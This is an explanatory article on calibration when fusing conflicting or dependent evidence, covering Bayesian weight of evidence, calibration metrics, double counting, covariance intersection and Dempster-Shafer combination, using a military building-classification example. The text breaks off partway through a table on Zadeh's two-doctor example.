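# Calibration failures when AI systems fuse conflicting evidence for high-stakes judgments

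## What is evidence fusion, and when is its confidence calibrated?

Evidence fusion, also called data fusion or information fusion, combines reports from several sources into one estimate or probability. Doctors combine symptoms with test results, radar engineers combine readings from several sensors that track one aircraft, and intelligence analysts combine photographs, intercepted messages and informants' reports. Language models now fuse evidence too. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) lists document retrieval, consensus among several AI agents and agents' stored memories as settings in which a model merges texts that often come from the same original source.

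An analyst might have to judge whether a building is military. A satellite image shows trucks and an antenna mast in the yard, and in an intercepted phone call a man tells a driver to bring fuel to that street, but an old database entry lists the building as a school. None of these settles the matter alone. Evidence fusion combines them into a single probability that the building is military, say 67%, which somebody then uses to decide whether to act. No method can get every such judgment right, but a good one can be calibrated, meaning that of all the buildings to which it gives 67%, about 67 in 100 turn out to be military.

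### How the evidence adds up

The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the hypothesis is true before the report arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds after taking the report into account. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

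*A defense of Columbo* (D'Agostini, 2010) explains the rule with two types of box. One type holds only white balls, and the other holds one white ball and twelve black ones. Someone picks a box and draws a white ball. A white ball is certain from the first type and has a 1 in 13 chance from the second, so the likelihood ratio is 13. The probability that the box is of the first type also depends on how likely that type was at the start. If both types were equally likely, the first now has a probability of about 93%. If the first was 13 times less likely than the second, the two are now equally likely. People often ignore these starting probabilities and read "a civilian building would look like this only 10% of the time" as "there is a 10% chance that this building is civilian", though the two probabilities can be very different.

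If we put the ball back, shake the box and draw white again, the second ball brings another factor of 13, for a combined factor of 169. We can multiply the factors because the draws are conditionally independent, which means that once the truth is fixed, knowing one source's error doesn't help predict another's. Conditionally independent sources can still agree. Someone who doesn't know which box is on the table and sees one white ball should expect the next to be white as well. Likewise, the image and the phone call will tend to agree because both respond to the same building. Conditional independence rules out any other link between the reports.

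Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so each report adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The statistician I. J. Good popularised the name "weight of evidence" for this amount. A common unit is the deciban, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With invented but plausible figures, the building comes out as follows:

| Evidence | Probability if military | Probability if civilian | Likelihood ratio | Decibans | Probability of "military" so far |
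|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior: one such building in five is military | – | – | (odds 1 to 4) | −6.0 | 20% |
| Image with trucks and mast | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | +7.8 | 60% |
| Call about fuel | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | +6.0 | 86% |
| Database entry "school" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1/3 | −4.8 | 67% |

The total is +3.0 decibans, or odds of 2 to 1. The dissenting source lowers the total by the weight of its evidence, rather than being outvoted or discarded. That weight is small because an old entry may well still list as a school a building that an army has since taken over. A fresh entry would count for more. If only 5% of military buildings had a current "school" listing, the likelihood ratio would be 1/18, and this one source would nearly cancel the other two, whose joint ratio is 24. The final probability would be 25%, a little above the initial 20%.

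When conditional independence fails, the weights of the reports can still be added, but the weights themselves change. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) gives the general formula, which computes the weight of each report given all the reports before it, so that a second report counts only for what it adds to the first. Suppose the person who interpreted the image had already read the transcript of the call and used it to decide what some blurred shapes were. Given the call, the image might then be worth a factor of 2 instead of 6. The final odds would fall to 2 to 3, or 40%, making "civilian" more likely even though the wording of all three reports is unchanged.

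### What calibration is and how to measure it

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the judgment is right. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the classic form, in which events that a forecaster gives a 30% probability occur 30% of the time in the long run. A system is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than the rate at which its judgments prove right, and underconfident when it is lower. A commander who refuses to act below 90% confidence accepts one error in ten. If the system's judgments at 90% are right only 70% of the time, the commander gets three errors in ten and cannot tell from the stated confidence.

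Dawid also proved that a coherent Bayesian, someone whose probabilities obey the rules of probability, expects to be well calibrated. That is a statement about expectation and offers no guarantee. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, add that the expectation always holds if the assessor learns the outcome of every earlier case before judging the next. Without such feedback it holds only under a further condition. Measuring calibration therefore takes a record of past judgments with known outcomes. Suppose a fusion system has such a record for 400 buildings:

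| Stated probability of "military" | Buildings | Proved military | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% |

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. When the stated probabilities vary continuously, the usual method, as *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) describes, is to split the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and plot one averaged point per bin. A perfectly calibrated system has all its points on the diagonal. Here the 90% point lies below the diagonal, at 0.7, which is overconfidence. The 10% point lies above it, at 0.2, which is also overconfidence because the system was 90% sure that those buildings were civilian and was right for only 80% of them. An overconfident system therefore gives a line flatter than the diagonal, and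 an underconfident system gives a steeper one. Some diagrams instead plot confidence in whichever answer the system favours, and in those a point below the diagonal always means overconfidence. *Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification* (2022) describes neural network classifiers as often prone to overconfidence, so their points typically fall below the diagonal in these diagrams.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. In the notation of *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024), it is

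ECE = Σᵢ P(i) · |oᵢ − eᵢ|

where P(i) is the fraction of all cases that fall into bin i, oᵢ the observed share in that bin and eᵢ the average stated probability. For the 400 buildings this is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.125.

The ECE depends on how the probabilities are binned, an instability that Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues warn of in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023). If all 400 buildings go into one bin, the average stated probability is 42.5% and the observed share is 40%. The ECE then drops from 0.125 to 0.025 because errors in opposite directions cancel. Dimitriadis and colleagues prefer a method that sets the bins from the data, requiring only that the observed share never falls as the stated probability rises.

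ECE's second and more serious weakness is that it doesn't measure whether forecasts help tell one building from another, which Dimitriadis and colleagues call discrimination. If 40% of the buildings are military, a forecaster who ignores every image and call and answers "40%" for each one is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but the forecasts are useless. ECE alone would rank this forecaster above a system that uses all the evidence but has an ECE above zero.

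The Brier score takes account of both qualities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote for the United States Weather Bureau, at a time when meteorologists had quarrelled for half a century over how to grade forecasts. The score that bears Brier's name is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ)²

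where pⱼ is the stated probability for case j and yⱼ is 1 if the hypothesis proved true and 0 if not. Lower is better. The score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating what they really believe. The constant 40% forecast scores 0.24. The overconfident fusion system scores 0.2125, so it is the better of the two despite its poor calibration.

Dimitriadis and colleagues split the Brier score into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, where uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast. For the fusion system that is 0.0175 − 0.045 + 0.24. Correcting its stated probabilities to 20%, 50% and 70% would remove the miscalibration term and lower the score to 0.195. Real solar flare forecasts show the same trade-off. Forecasts from the Korean Space Weather Agency had less miscalibration than those from Belgium's Royal Observatory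 (0.007 against 0.014), but the Belgian forecasts discriminated better (0.053 against 0.035) and had the better Brier score (0.172 against 0.184).

Language models can show the opposite pattern, ranking hypotheses well but assigning them poor probabilities. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models biological hypotheses with up to 16 related experimental results and asked for the probability that each hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses were true, so always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three-quarters of the time, but their Brier scores were no better than 0.25, mainly because their probabilities were too low.

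All of these measures are averages over a record, and an average can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a system states 80% confidence for each of 100 buildings and judges 80 of them correctly. In 70 cases the sources agreed, and it was right 63 times, or 90%. In the other 30 the sources conflicted, and it was right 17 times, or 57%. The reliability diagram shows a point exactly on the diagonal, even though the system was overconfident when the sources conflicted. To detect this, a test of fusion has to break the record down by how the sources relate to each other.

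### The three assumptions

The sum of decibans gives a calibrated answer only if three things hold, besides a sound prior.

Calibration requires that the sources' reliabilities are known. If they are not, the likelihood ratios are wrong, and a source that is worse than assumed moves the odds further than it should. A bad source does no harm if its reliability is known. For example, a source that errs 40% of the time, whichever answer is true, has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and moves the odds only a little. However, the survey *Reliability in information fusion* (2004) found that most fusion methods presume all sources to be reliable.

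A source's likelihood ratios can be checked for calibration, just as probabilities can. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition used in speaker recognition research, which is that the likelihood ratio of the stated likelihood ratio must equal the stated one. For example, a calibrated sensor reports "6" six times as often for military buildings as for civilian ones. Igoe and colleagues ran a related test on language models, comparing the size of each change in a model's belief with the change in the odds that the outcomes justified. Every model updated too much on average. The worst, a small open model that answered without reasoning first, made updates about eight times too large.

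Calibrated confidence requires knowing how the sources depend on one another. Otherwise, reports that share an error count as separate evidence (double counting), and the result is overconfident. Bayes' rule gives an exact posterior even for dependent sources if the process that generates the reports is fully specified, including the dependence, and Shao and colleagues build their tests of language models on that fact. In simulations for *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), every report went back to a single piece of evidence. As the reports multiplied, a calculation that allowed for this stayed close to calibrated, while one that assumed independence grew steadily more overconfident. In practice, a person may have to spot the dependence. *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (2013) describes a military system that combines evidence by Dempster's rule, a way of merging degrees of belief,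 and assumes that the operator can recognise when two intelligence reports quote the same source.

Calibration requires the truth to be among the hypotheses considered. If it is not, the calculation still divides 100% of the probability among the wrong answers. El-Mahassni (2019), in *A protocol for selecting a rule of combination*, calls this requirement the closed-world assumption and warns that a sensor with a fixed library of cyber attacks may misidentify a new one. D'Agostini points out that adding a hypothesis changes the absolute probabilities of the old ones but not their relative odds. In the example, the odds of "military" to "civilian" were 2 to 1. If a third hypothesis, a base that the army left last month, is as probable as "civilian", those odds stay the same, but the probability of "military" drops from 67% to 50%.

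### Conflict is not dependence

Sources conflict when they support hypotheses that cannot all be true. Dependence concerns how the reports came about. Reports can show either, both or neither. The image and the call show neither if nobody consulted one to interpret the other. The image and the old school entry conflict but have no common cause of error. The call and a second agency's summary of it agree perfectly but are dependent. If two analysts study the same blurred photograph and one sees army trucks while the other sees farm machinery, their reports conflict and are also dependent, because the blur can mislead either analyst.

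If the three assumptions hold, conflict needs no special treatment, as the database entry showed. Frequent conflict is a sign that they do not hold. Two independent sources that each err once in a hundred yes-or-no cases should contradict each other in about 2% of cases. If they do so in 20%, at least one is much less reliable than assumed, or the truth is often something that neither can report. Dependence tends to hide this sign, because copies never contradict each other, and sources that share a flaw can agree more often than good sources do. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026), a paper on robots that work alongside people, cites earlier research in which, for this reason, a majority does not automatically strengthen a conclusion. An analyst can see conflict by reading the reports, but finding dependence usually requires their provenance, the record of where each report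 came from and which earlier reports it rests on.

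## What happens when several reports share one source?

Suppose six reports say that a building is military. Each comes from a source that is right 65% of the time, whether or not the building is military, and the prior odds are even. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. If the six are conditionally independent, the posterior odds are 1.86⁶, about 41 to 1, and the probability that the building is military is 97.6%. If instead only two sources looked at the building and the other four reports are copies of theirs, the copies add no evidence. The odds are then 1.86², about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77.5%. A system that multiplies all six ratios still reports 97.6%, which implies an error rate of about 1 in 42 when the actual rate is more than 1 in 5.

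Double counting also makes these overconfident judgments more frequent. Six independent sources of this quality would all agree on only 8% of buildings. Two sources agree on 54.5%, and their copies then agree too, so the system would assign 97.6% confidence to its judgments on more than half of all buildings. If reports agree unanimously far more often than their sources' reliabilities would predict if they were independent, that is a good sign that copies are being counted as separate evidence.

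When the two sources disagree, copied reports can wrongly tip the judgment toward the source that was repeated more often. One source for "military" and one equally good source for "civilian" leave the odds even. But if five of the six reports repeat the "military" source and only one comes from the "civilian" source, multiplying the ratios leaves a surplus of four reports for "military" and a stated probability of 92%.

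### Partly shared errors

Most dependent reports share only some of their errors. Ten analysts who measure a runway on the same photograph are all affected by the lens's distortion, but each also makes separate mistakes. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as some smaller number of independent ones.

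The formula is easy to derive for numerical estimates. Suppose k estimates have the same error variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation r. The sum of the errors then has a variance made up of k terms of size v and k(k − 1) covariances of size rv. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average, v[1 + (k − 1)r]/k. An average of n independent estimates would have variance v/n, so the k dependent estimates are worth

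n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

independent ones.

| Correlation r | 2 estimates | 10 estimates | 100 estimates | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.3 between each pair are worth 2.7 independent ones. Adding ninety more raises that by only about half an estimate, and the total never exceeds about 3.3, however many there are.

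The ceiling exists because averaging reduces only the errors that the estimates do not share. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* splits each report's error into the error of the common source, with variance σ², and the error of whoever reads it, with variance ν². The correlation between two reports' errors is then σ²/(σ² + ν²), and the average of m reports has variance σ² + ν²/m. Suppose the lens distortion has a variance of 3 square metres and each analyst's own errors have a variance of 7. One analyst's measurement then has a variance of 10, and the average of ten has a variance of 3.7, though a calculation that assumed independence would give 1.0. The variance never falls below 3, however many analysts there are. If habits from the same training also gave the analysts' own errors a correlation of 0.5, the minimum would rise to 6.5.

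Counting all ten measurements as one would be equally wrong. Ten analysts reduce the variance from 10 to 3.7, and a rule that discarded nine of the measurements as duplicates would lose that improvement.

The simulations in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* correspond to a correlation of 0.5, at which 32 reports are as informative as 1.94 independent ones. Intervals calculated by assuming independence should have contained the truth 95% of the time. They did with one report, but contained it only 83% of the time with four reports and 38% with 32.

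For yes-or-no reports the formula is only an approximation, but it can still be used to scale the weight of evidence. If the six reports on the building form two groups of three, with a correlation r of 0.5 inside each group, each group is worth 1.5 independent reports and all six are worth 3. The probability is then 86%, between the 77.5% if each group consisted of copies of one report and the 97.6% if all six reports were independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* cites a 2026 method by Wu that discounts reports with a common origin in this way, and warns that the discount is not generally the right one outside the model with normal errors and equal correlations. The discount also requires knowing r, which takes a record of past errors. In a network whose members pass estimates to one another, r can change with every message.

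### Estimates that come back

Two radar stations, A and B, each estimate a vehicle's position along a road. Their errors are independent, each with a variance of 4 square metres (a standard error of 2 metres). A sends its estimate to B, which fuses it with its own and correctly gets a variance of 2, or a standard error of 1.4 metres. B then sends the result back. If A treats this as independent evidence and fuses it with its original estimate, A's measurement counts twice and the stated variance falls to 1.33. Each further message counts the old measurements again. After ten messages, with no new measurements, the receiving station's stated standard error is 17 centimetres, but the actual standard error is still 1.45 metres.

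Engineers call this data incest or rumour propagation. Abu Bakr and Lee (2017), in *Distributed Multisensor Data Fusion under Unknown Correlation and Data Inconsistency*, describe two ways it happens. Information can circulate through a loop and return, as it does here, or it can travel along several paths from one sensor to the same fusion point. A ban on replying to the sender would not prevent the second, because it doesn't need a loop.

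Besides understating its error, the station gives new measurements too little weight. A new measurement as accurate as each of the original two should get about a third of the weight in the next estimate, but after the ten messages it gets less than 1%. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024), a review of the field, shows the same effect in a simulation of a road junction, where a car and a truck each track a van and exchange their estimates. Fusion that ignores the dependence does fairly well at first. As the double counting builds up, the stated error becomes too small for new measurements to correct the estimate, which overshoots when the van turns. This result comes from a single run, which the review describes as typical.

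If a station knows exactly what information it shares with an incoming estimate, it can subtract the shared part. Information here is the inverse of variance. If station A holds 1/4 and station B sends back 1/2, of which 1/4 came from A, the correct total is 1/4 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/2. This works for two stations with good records. In a larger network, Noack, Sijs and colleagues point out in *Decentralized Data Fusion with Inverse Covariance Intersection*, the records have to track every path the information takes, and this does not work if the network's connections change. Forwarding all the raw measurements instead may take too much bandwidth. Sending everything to one centre allows optimal fusion, but if the centre fails, the whole system fails.

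Even perfect records of who sent what would miss some of the dependence. Forsling and colleagues list two causes that can arise without any exchange of estimates. Sensors can interfere with each other, which correlates their noise, and trackers can make the same wrong prediction about the object they are tracking. If the van brakes unexpectedly, the car and the truck will both have placed it too far ahead, even if they have never communicated. After a few time steps, these shared prediction errors mix with any information the trackers have exchanged, and simple subtraction no longer works.

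### Fusing without knowing the dependence

In 1997 Julier and Uhlmann proposed a rule, covariance intersection, that is safe whatever the dependence between two estimates. For a position on a map, the uncertainty of an estimate takes the form of a covariance matrix, which holds the error variance along each axis and the covariance between the two errors. The matrix diag(1, 4), for example, means a variance of 1 from east to west, 4 from north to south, and no covariance. The inverse of the matrix measures information, and for independent estimates the information adds up:

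P⁻¹ = P₁⁻¹ + P₂⁻¹

Applying this formula to dependent estimates is what the literature calls naive fusion.

To see what is safe instead, consider the error of any weighted combination of the two estimates, measured in any one direction. It has the form a + b, where a comes from one estimate's error and b from the other's. Its mean square is

E(a + b)² = E a² + E b² + 2E ab

Only the last term depends on the unknown correlation. Since a square is never negative, (√c·a − b/√c)² ≥ 0 for any positive number c, and therefore 2ab ≤ c·a² + b²/c. Putting this into the equation removes the unknown term:

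E(a + b)² ≤ (1 + c)·E a² + (1 + 1/c)·E b²

If ω stands for 1/(1 + c), which lies between 0 and 1, the two factors are 1/ω and 1/(1 − ω). The right-hand side is then exactly the error that the combination would have if the estimates were independent and their covariances were P₁/ω and P₂/(1 − ω). It is therefore safe to inflate the two covariances by these factors and fuse the estimates as if they were independent:

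P⁻¹ = ω·P₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)·P₂⁻¹

x = P·(ω·P₁⁻¹·x₁ + (1 − ω)·P₂⁻¹·x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two estimates and x is the fused one. Because the weights ω and 1 − ω add up to one, any information that both estimates contain counts only once.

The rule guarantees that the stated covariance is at least as large as the actual mean squared error in every direction, for every possible correlation. Fusion with this property is called conservative. But Forsling and colleagues require each input to be conservative too. A source that understates its own error passes the understatement on. The stated covariance also doesn't depend on how far apart the two estimates are, so it stays the same even when they contradict each other.

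Suppose one sensor has covariance diag(1, 4) and the other diag(4, 1), as when two cameras view a vehicle from different sides and each is accurate across its line of sight but poor at judging distance. Naive fusion adds the inverse variances, 1 and 1/4, on each axis, which gives a variance of 1/1.25 = 0.8. Covariance intersection with equal weights halves that sum, which doubles the variance to 1.6. Both rules give the same fused position and differ only in the stated uncertainty.

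The correct variance depends on the unknown correlation between the errors. If the errors are independent, the actual variance is 0.8, so covariance intersection, which gives 1.6, is underconfident by a factor of two. In the worst case, the actual variance is 1.44 along each axis and 1.6 along the diagonals between them. A variance of 1.6 is therefore no larger than necessary for someone who must be safe against every correlation.

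### What the caution costs

The cameras are a favourable case because each is good where the other is poor. Either one alone has variances that sum to 5, and covariance intersection reduces this to 3.2. If both cameras were on the same spot and had covariance diag(1, 4), combining them would not reduce the variances. Any choice of ω would return diag(1, 4), because the rule must allow for the second camera being a perfect copy of the first.

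With a single number to estimate, covariance intersection never gives a lower stated variance than the best single source. If one source has a variance of 1 and another a variance of 4, the stated variance is lowest at ω = 1, which ignores the worse source. A hundred equally good thermometers therefore count as one. Under Clemen and Winkler's formula, they would count as 3.3 independent thermometers if their errors had a correlation of 0.3, and as a hundred if the errors were uncorrelated.

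Changing ω cannot avoid this when the correlation is entirely unknown. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection is then the optimal bounding rule for two estimates, though not necessarily for three or more. *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (2025) reports that it is also optimal when each estimate covers only part of the quantities of interest. A less cautious result therefore requires some knowledge of how the estimates depend on each other.

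Split covariance intersection uses knowledge of which errors could be shared. *Optimality of Split Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2023) treats each estimate's error as the sum of two components, with the unknown correlation affecting only one of them. The derivation above then requires inflating only that component. Suppose that half of each camera's variance comes from a map that both may have used, and the other half from its own independent noise. With equal weights, the inflated covariances are diag(1.5, 6) and diag(6, 1.5), and the fused variance is 1.2 per axis instead of 1.6. Noack and colleagues consider the method hard to apply in networks because the nodes cannot identify the independent parts.

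Their own method, inverse covariance intersection, doesn't need the split. It assumes that the estimates are dependent only because they contain some of the same information, in an unknown amount. If the amount were known, one would subtract it, as station A did. As it is unknown, the method subtracts an upper limit on what the two can have in common:

P⁻¹ = P₁⁻¹ + P₂⁻¹ − (ω·P₁ + (1 − ω)·P₂)⁻¹

For the cameras at equal weights, this is 1.25 − 0.4 = 0.85 on each axis, a variance of 1.18 (1/0.85). Noack and colleagues prove that, with a suitable ω, the result is never more conservative than covariance intersection. They also ran 50,000 simulations of a ten-node network in which information could reach the last node more than once by different paths. Naive fusion severely underestimated the error at the last node. Neither conservative method underestimated it, but the inverse method's estimate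 was far lower than covariance intersection's, and its actual error was also smaller.

| Method | Assumption about the errors | Stated variance per axis |
|---|---|---|
| Naive fusion | They are independent | 0.8 |
| Inverse covariance intersection | They are dependent only through shared information | 1.18 |
| Split covariance intersection | Half of each variance is independent | 1.2 |
| Covariance intersection | None | 1.6 |

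The lower figures are safe only if the assumptions hold. Unexpected braking by the vehicle, for example, correlates the cameras' errors even without any shared information. If the correlation can take any form, the actual variance of the inverse method's estimate can reach 1.8 along a diagonal, about 50% above the stated 1.18. Noack and colleagues leave such common noise to further study.

Later research has focused on what can be known about the dependence. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2024) describes fusion with unknown correlation as a mature subject and fusion with partly known correlation as an active one, and develops the case of unknown common noise. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) extends the split method to correlated components. Overlapping covariance intersection (Pedroso, Batista and Heemels, 2026), the newest variant cited in *Epistemic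 Sybil Resistance*, uses partial knowledge of the correlation's structure. A provenance record could supply that kind of knowledge.

### A cautious rule for degrees of belief

Conservative rules also exist for evidence not expressed as numbers with variances. *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) introduces one for belief functions, which let a source give part of its support to a hypothesis and leave the rest uncommitted. When independent sources support the same hypothesis, Dempster's rule multiplies the uncommitted parts. Denœux's cautious rule takes the smaller one instead, so combining a report with itself changes nothing.

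For example, suppose a photograph, an intercepted call and an informant all point to "military", and taken alone would leave 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5 uncommitted, respectively. One analyst combines the photograph with the call and leaves 0.28 uncommitted. Another combines the same photograph with the informant and leaves 0.20. Dempster's rule multiplies the two results to get 0.056, or 94% support for "military", but this counts the photograph twice. Counting each item once would give 86%. The cautious rule takes the smaller figure, 0.20, and gives 80%. This counts the photograph once but leaves out the call, the weaker of the two items the analysts did not share.

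The cautious rule can produce a more strongly committed result than the ordinary rule without normalisation, as Denœux shows in an example with more complicated belief functions. It also assumes that the sources are reliable, so it protects against overlap but not against bad evidence.

### Why the reports alone cannot settle it

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* proves that no rule can guarantee that it will discount copies and give independent reports their full weight if it sees only the reports. The title refers to Sybil attacks, in which one participant in a computer network poses as many. An epistemic Sybil is a report that adds no information about the truth to the reports already in hand, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

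The proof needs only two reports. Suppose again that the odds are even and that each report is right 65% of the time. Both say "military". In one possible world the second report is a copy of the first, so the correct probability is 65%. In another the two are independent, so the correct probability is

0.65² / (0.65² + 0.35²) = 77.5%

A rule that sees only the reports receives the same input in both worlds and must give the same answer, q. The two correct answers are 12.5 percentage points apart, so q misses at least one of them by 6.3 points or more. For a general reliability p between ½ and 1, the unavoidable error is at least

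p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / (2[p² + (1 − p)²])

Choosing the answer at random doesn't help, because the average errors in the two worlds still add up to at least the distance between the correct answers. The result holds even when the rule is given the exact value of p. The problem gets worse with more reports. Six reports that agree warrant 65% confidence if five are copies of the sixth and 97.6% if all are independent, so any single answer is at least 16 points off in one of the two worlds.

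Other kinds of dependence widen the range further. Two sources might misjudge the same 35% of civilian buildings but never the same military building. Two reports of "military" would then justify only 46% confidence that a building is military. If the sources never misjudged the same building of either type, two such reports would make it certain that the building is military. In both cases, each source is right 65% of the time on both types of building.

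The theorem still allows calibration on average. Suppose a system knows that half of the report pairs it receives are copies and half are independent, but not which. Copies agree more often than independent reports do, so about 65% of the agreeing pairs are copies. Bayes' rule gives a 69.4% probability that an agreeing pair is correct. That figure is calibrated over all agreeing pairs, but it is too high for the copies and too low for the independent pairs. If copying is more common in some situations, such as when a rumour spreads during a crisis, a system that is calibrated on average will be overconfident in those situations.

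The theorem also concerns a single set of reports. A history of the same two sources can help show whether they are independent, because independent sources of this quality contradict each other in 45.5% of cases and copies never do. Similar wording may also suggest a common origin, although independent witnesses may use the same words and a copyist may change them.

The theorem does not cover information about how the reports were produced. If provenance shows that the second report is a summary of the first, written without any other knowledge of the building, the system can safely ignore it. If provenance shows only that two analysts used the same photograph, the system also needs to know how much of their error comes from the photograph and how much from the analysts. In the runway example, accounting for the shared error gave a variance of 3.7, whereas assuming independence would have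 given 1.0. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* therefore bases the weight of a report on a record of its origins and a model of the dependence those origins create. With both, the system can combine the reports using ordinary Bayesian calculation.

Reports may not be independent even when their provenance shows separate origins. The same weather can affect two sensors, and two documents can rest on a source that nobody recorded. The provenance record may also be false. If independent reports carry more weight than copies, anyone who wants to be believed has a reason to hide that a report is a copy.

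## What happens when sources contradict each other?

Researchers have argued since 1979 about how a fusion rule should handle contradictory reports. Most of the argument concerns Dempster-Shafer theory, also called evidence theory, which grew out of papers that the statistician Arthur Dempster published in 1967 and 1968 and a book that Glenn Shafer published in 1976.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

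The belief functions in the last section belong to this theory. Each source spreads a total mass of 1 over sets of hypotheses, and whatever it puts on the set of all hypotheses is uncommitted. Suppose an informant says a building is military, and there is an 80% chance that the informant knows. The report puts 0.8 on {military} and 0.2 on {military, civilian}. The 0.2 favours neither hypothesis, whereas ordinary probability would have to divide it between them.

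The belief in a hypothesis A is the mass that implies it, and its plausibility is the mass that does not contradict it:

Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over all sets B contained in A

Pl(A) = sum of m(B) over all sets B that overlap with A

"Military" therefore has a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 1, and "civilian" has 0 and 0.2.

Dempster's rule combines two independent sources by multiplying each mass of one by each mass of the other. A product goes to whatever hypotheses the two sets have in common. If they have none in common, the product counts as conflict, and the total conflict is K. The rule deletes K and divides the remaining masses by 1 − K, so that they add up to 1 again:

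m(A) = [sum of m₁(B)·m₂(C) over all B and C whose overlap is A] / (1 − K)

Suppose a database puts 0.6 on "civilian" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. The products are:

| | Database: civilian (0.6) | Database: uncommitted (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Informant: military (0.8) | conflict, 0.48 | military, 0.32 |
| Informant: uncommitted (0.2) | civilian, 0.12 | uncommitted, 0.08 |

Dividing by 0.52 gives 0.62 for "military", 0.23 for "civilian" and 0.15 uncommitted. "Military" has a belief of 62% and a plausibility of 77%.

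Belief and plausibility can be too close together to serve as the lowest and highest probabilities that the evidence allows. In *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, Xu, Yang and Wang (2025) give an example in which one source puts 0.8 on a hypothesis and 0.1 against it, the other puts 0.6 on it and 0.2 against it, and both leave the rest uncommitted. Dempster's rule gives the hypothesis a belief of 0.897 and a plausibility of 0.923. If each source had assigned its uncommitted mass to the hypothesis before the combination, the result would have been 0.973, well above the plausibility.

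### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. Two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. One gives meningitis 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. The other gives concussion 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. Almost all the products are conflicts:

- meningitis against concussion: 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801
- meningitis against tumour: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099
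- tumour against concussion: 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099

K is therefore 0.9999. The only remaining product pairs tumour with tumour, 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and dividing it by 1 − K gives exactly 1. Under the rule, the tumour is certain, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. If the three diseases start out equally probable and the doctors' numbers serve as likelihoods, the products are 0.99 × 0 for meningitis, 0 × 0.99 for concussion and 0.01 × 0.01 for the tumour. Only the tumour's product is above zero, so its probability is again 1. Xu and colleagues prove that the two rules always agree when all the mass is on single hypotheses, if the prior is used only once and each later report is expressed as likelihoods scaled to add up to 1.

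That condition is easy to break, because people usually report probabilities that already include a prior. In an example that Xu and colleagues take from critics of Dempster's rule, a hypothesis has a prior probability of 20%, and three independent pieces of evidence would separately change it to 10%, 50% and 60%. Together they make it 73% probable. Applying the rule to the three posteriors would give 14%, because it would count the low prior three times, the same kind of error as counting one report twice.

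The tumour becomes certain because one doctor assigns zero to concussion and the other assigns zero to meningitis. If both are right, only the tumour remains. It would be just as certain if both doctors had given it 0.3 or one in a million instead of 0.01. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) calls this independence from the input values hard to accept in practical applications.

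Replacing each zero with 0.001 gives meningitis and concussion a product of 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 each, against 0.0001 for the tumour, whose probability falls to about 5%. But the result depends on the replacement value. The tumour's probability would be 34% with 0.0001 and 83% with 0.00001. Few doctors could say whether they wrongly exclude a disease once in a thousand cases or once in a hundred thousand.

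Shafer's discounting method asks instead how reliable each source is. It multiplies all of a source's masses by its reliability and leaves the remainder uncommitted. At 90% reliability, the doctor who diagnosed meningitis gives it 0.891, gives the tumour 0.009 and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. Combining the two discounted reports gives:

| | Before normalisation | After dividing by 0.190 |
|---|---|---|
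| Meningitis | 0.0891 | 0.469 |
| Concussion | 0.0891 | 0.469 |
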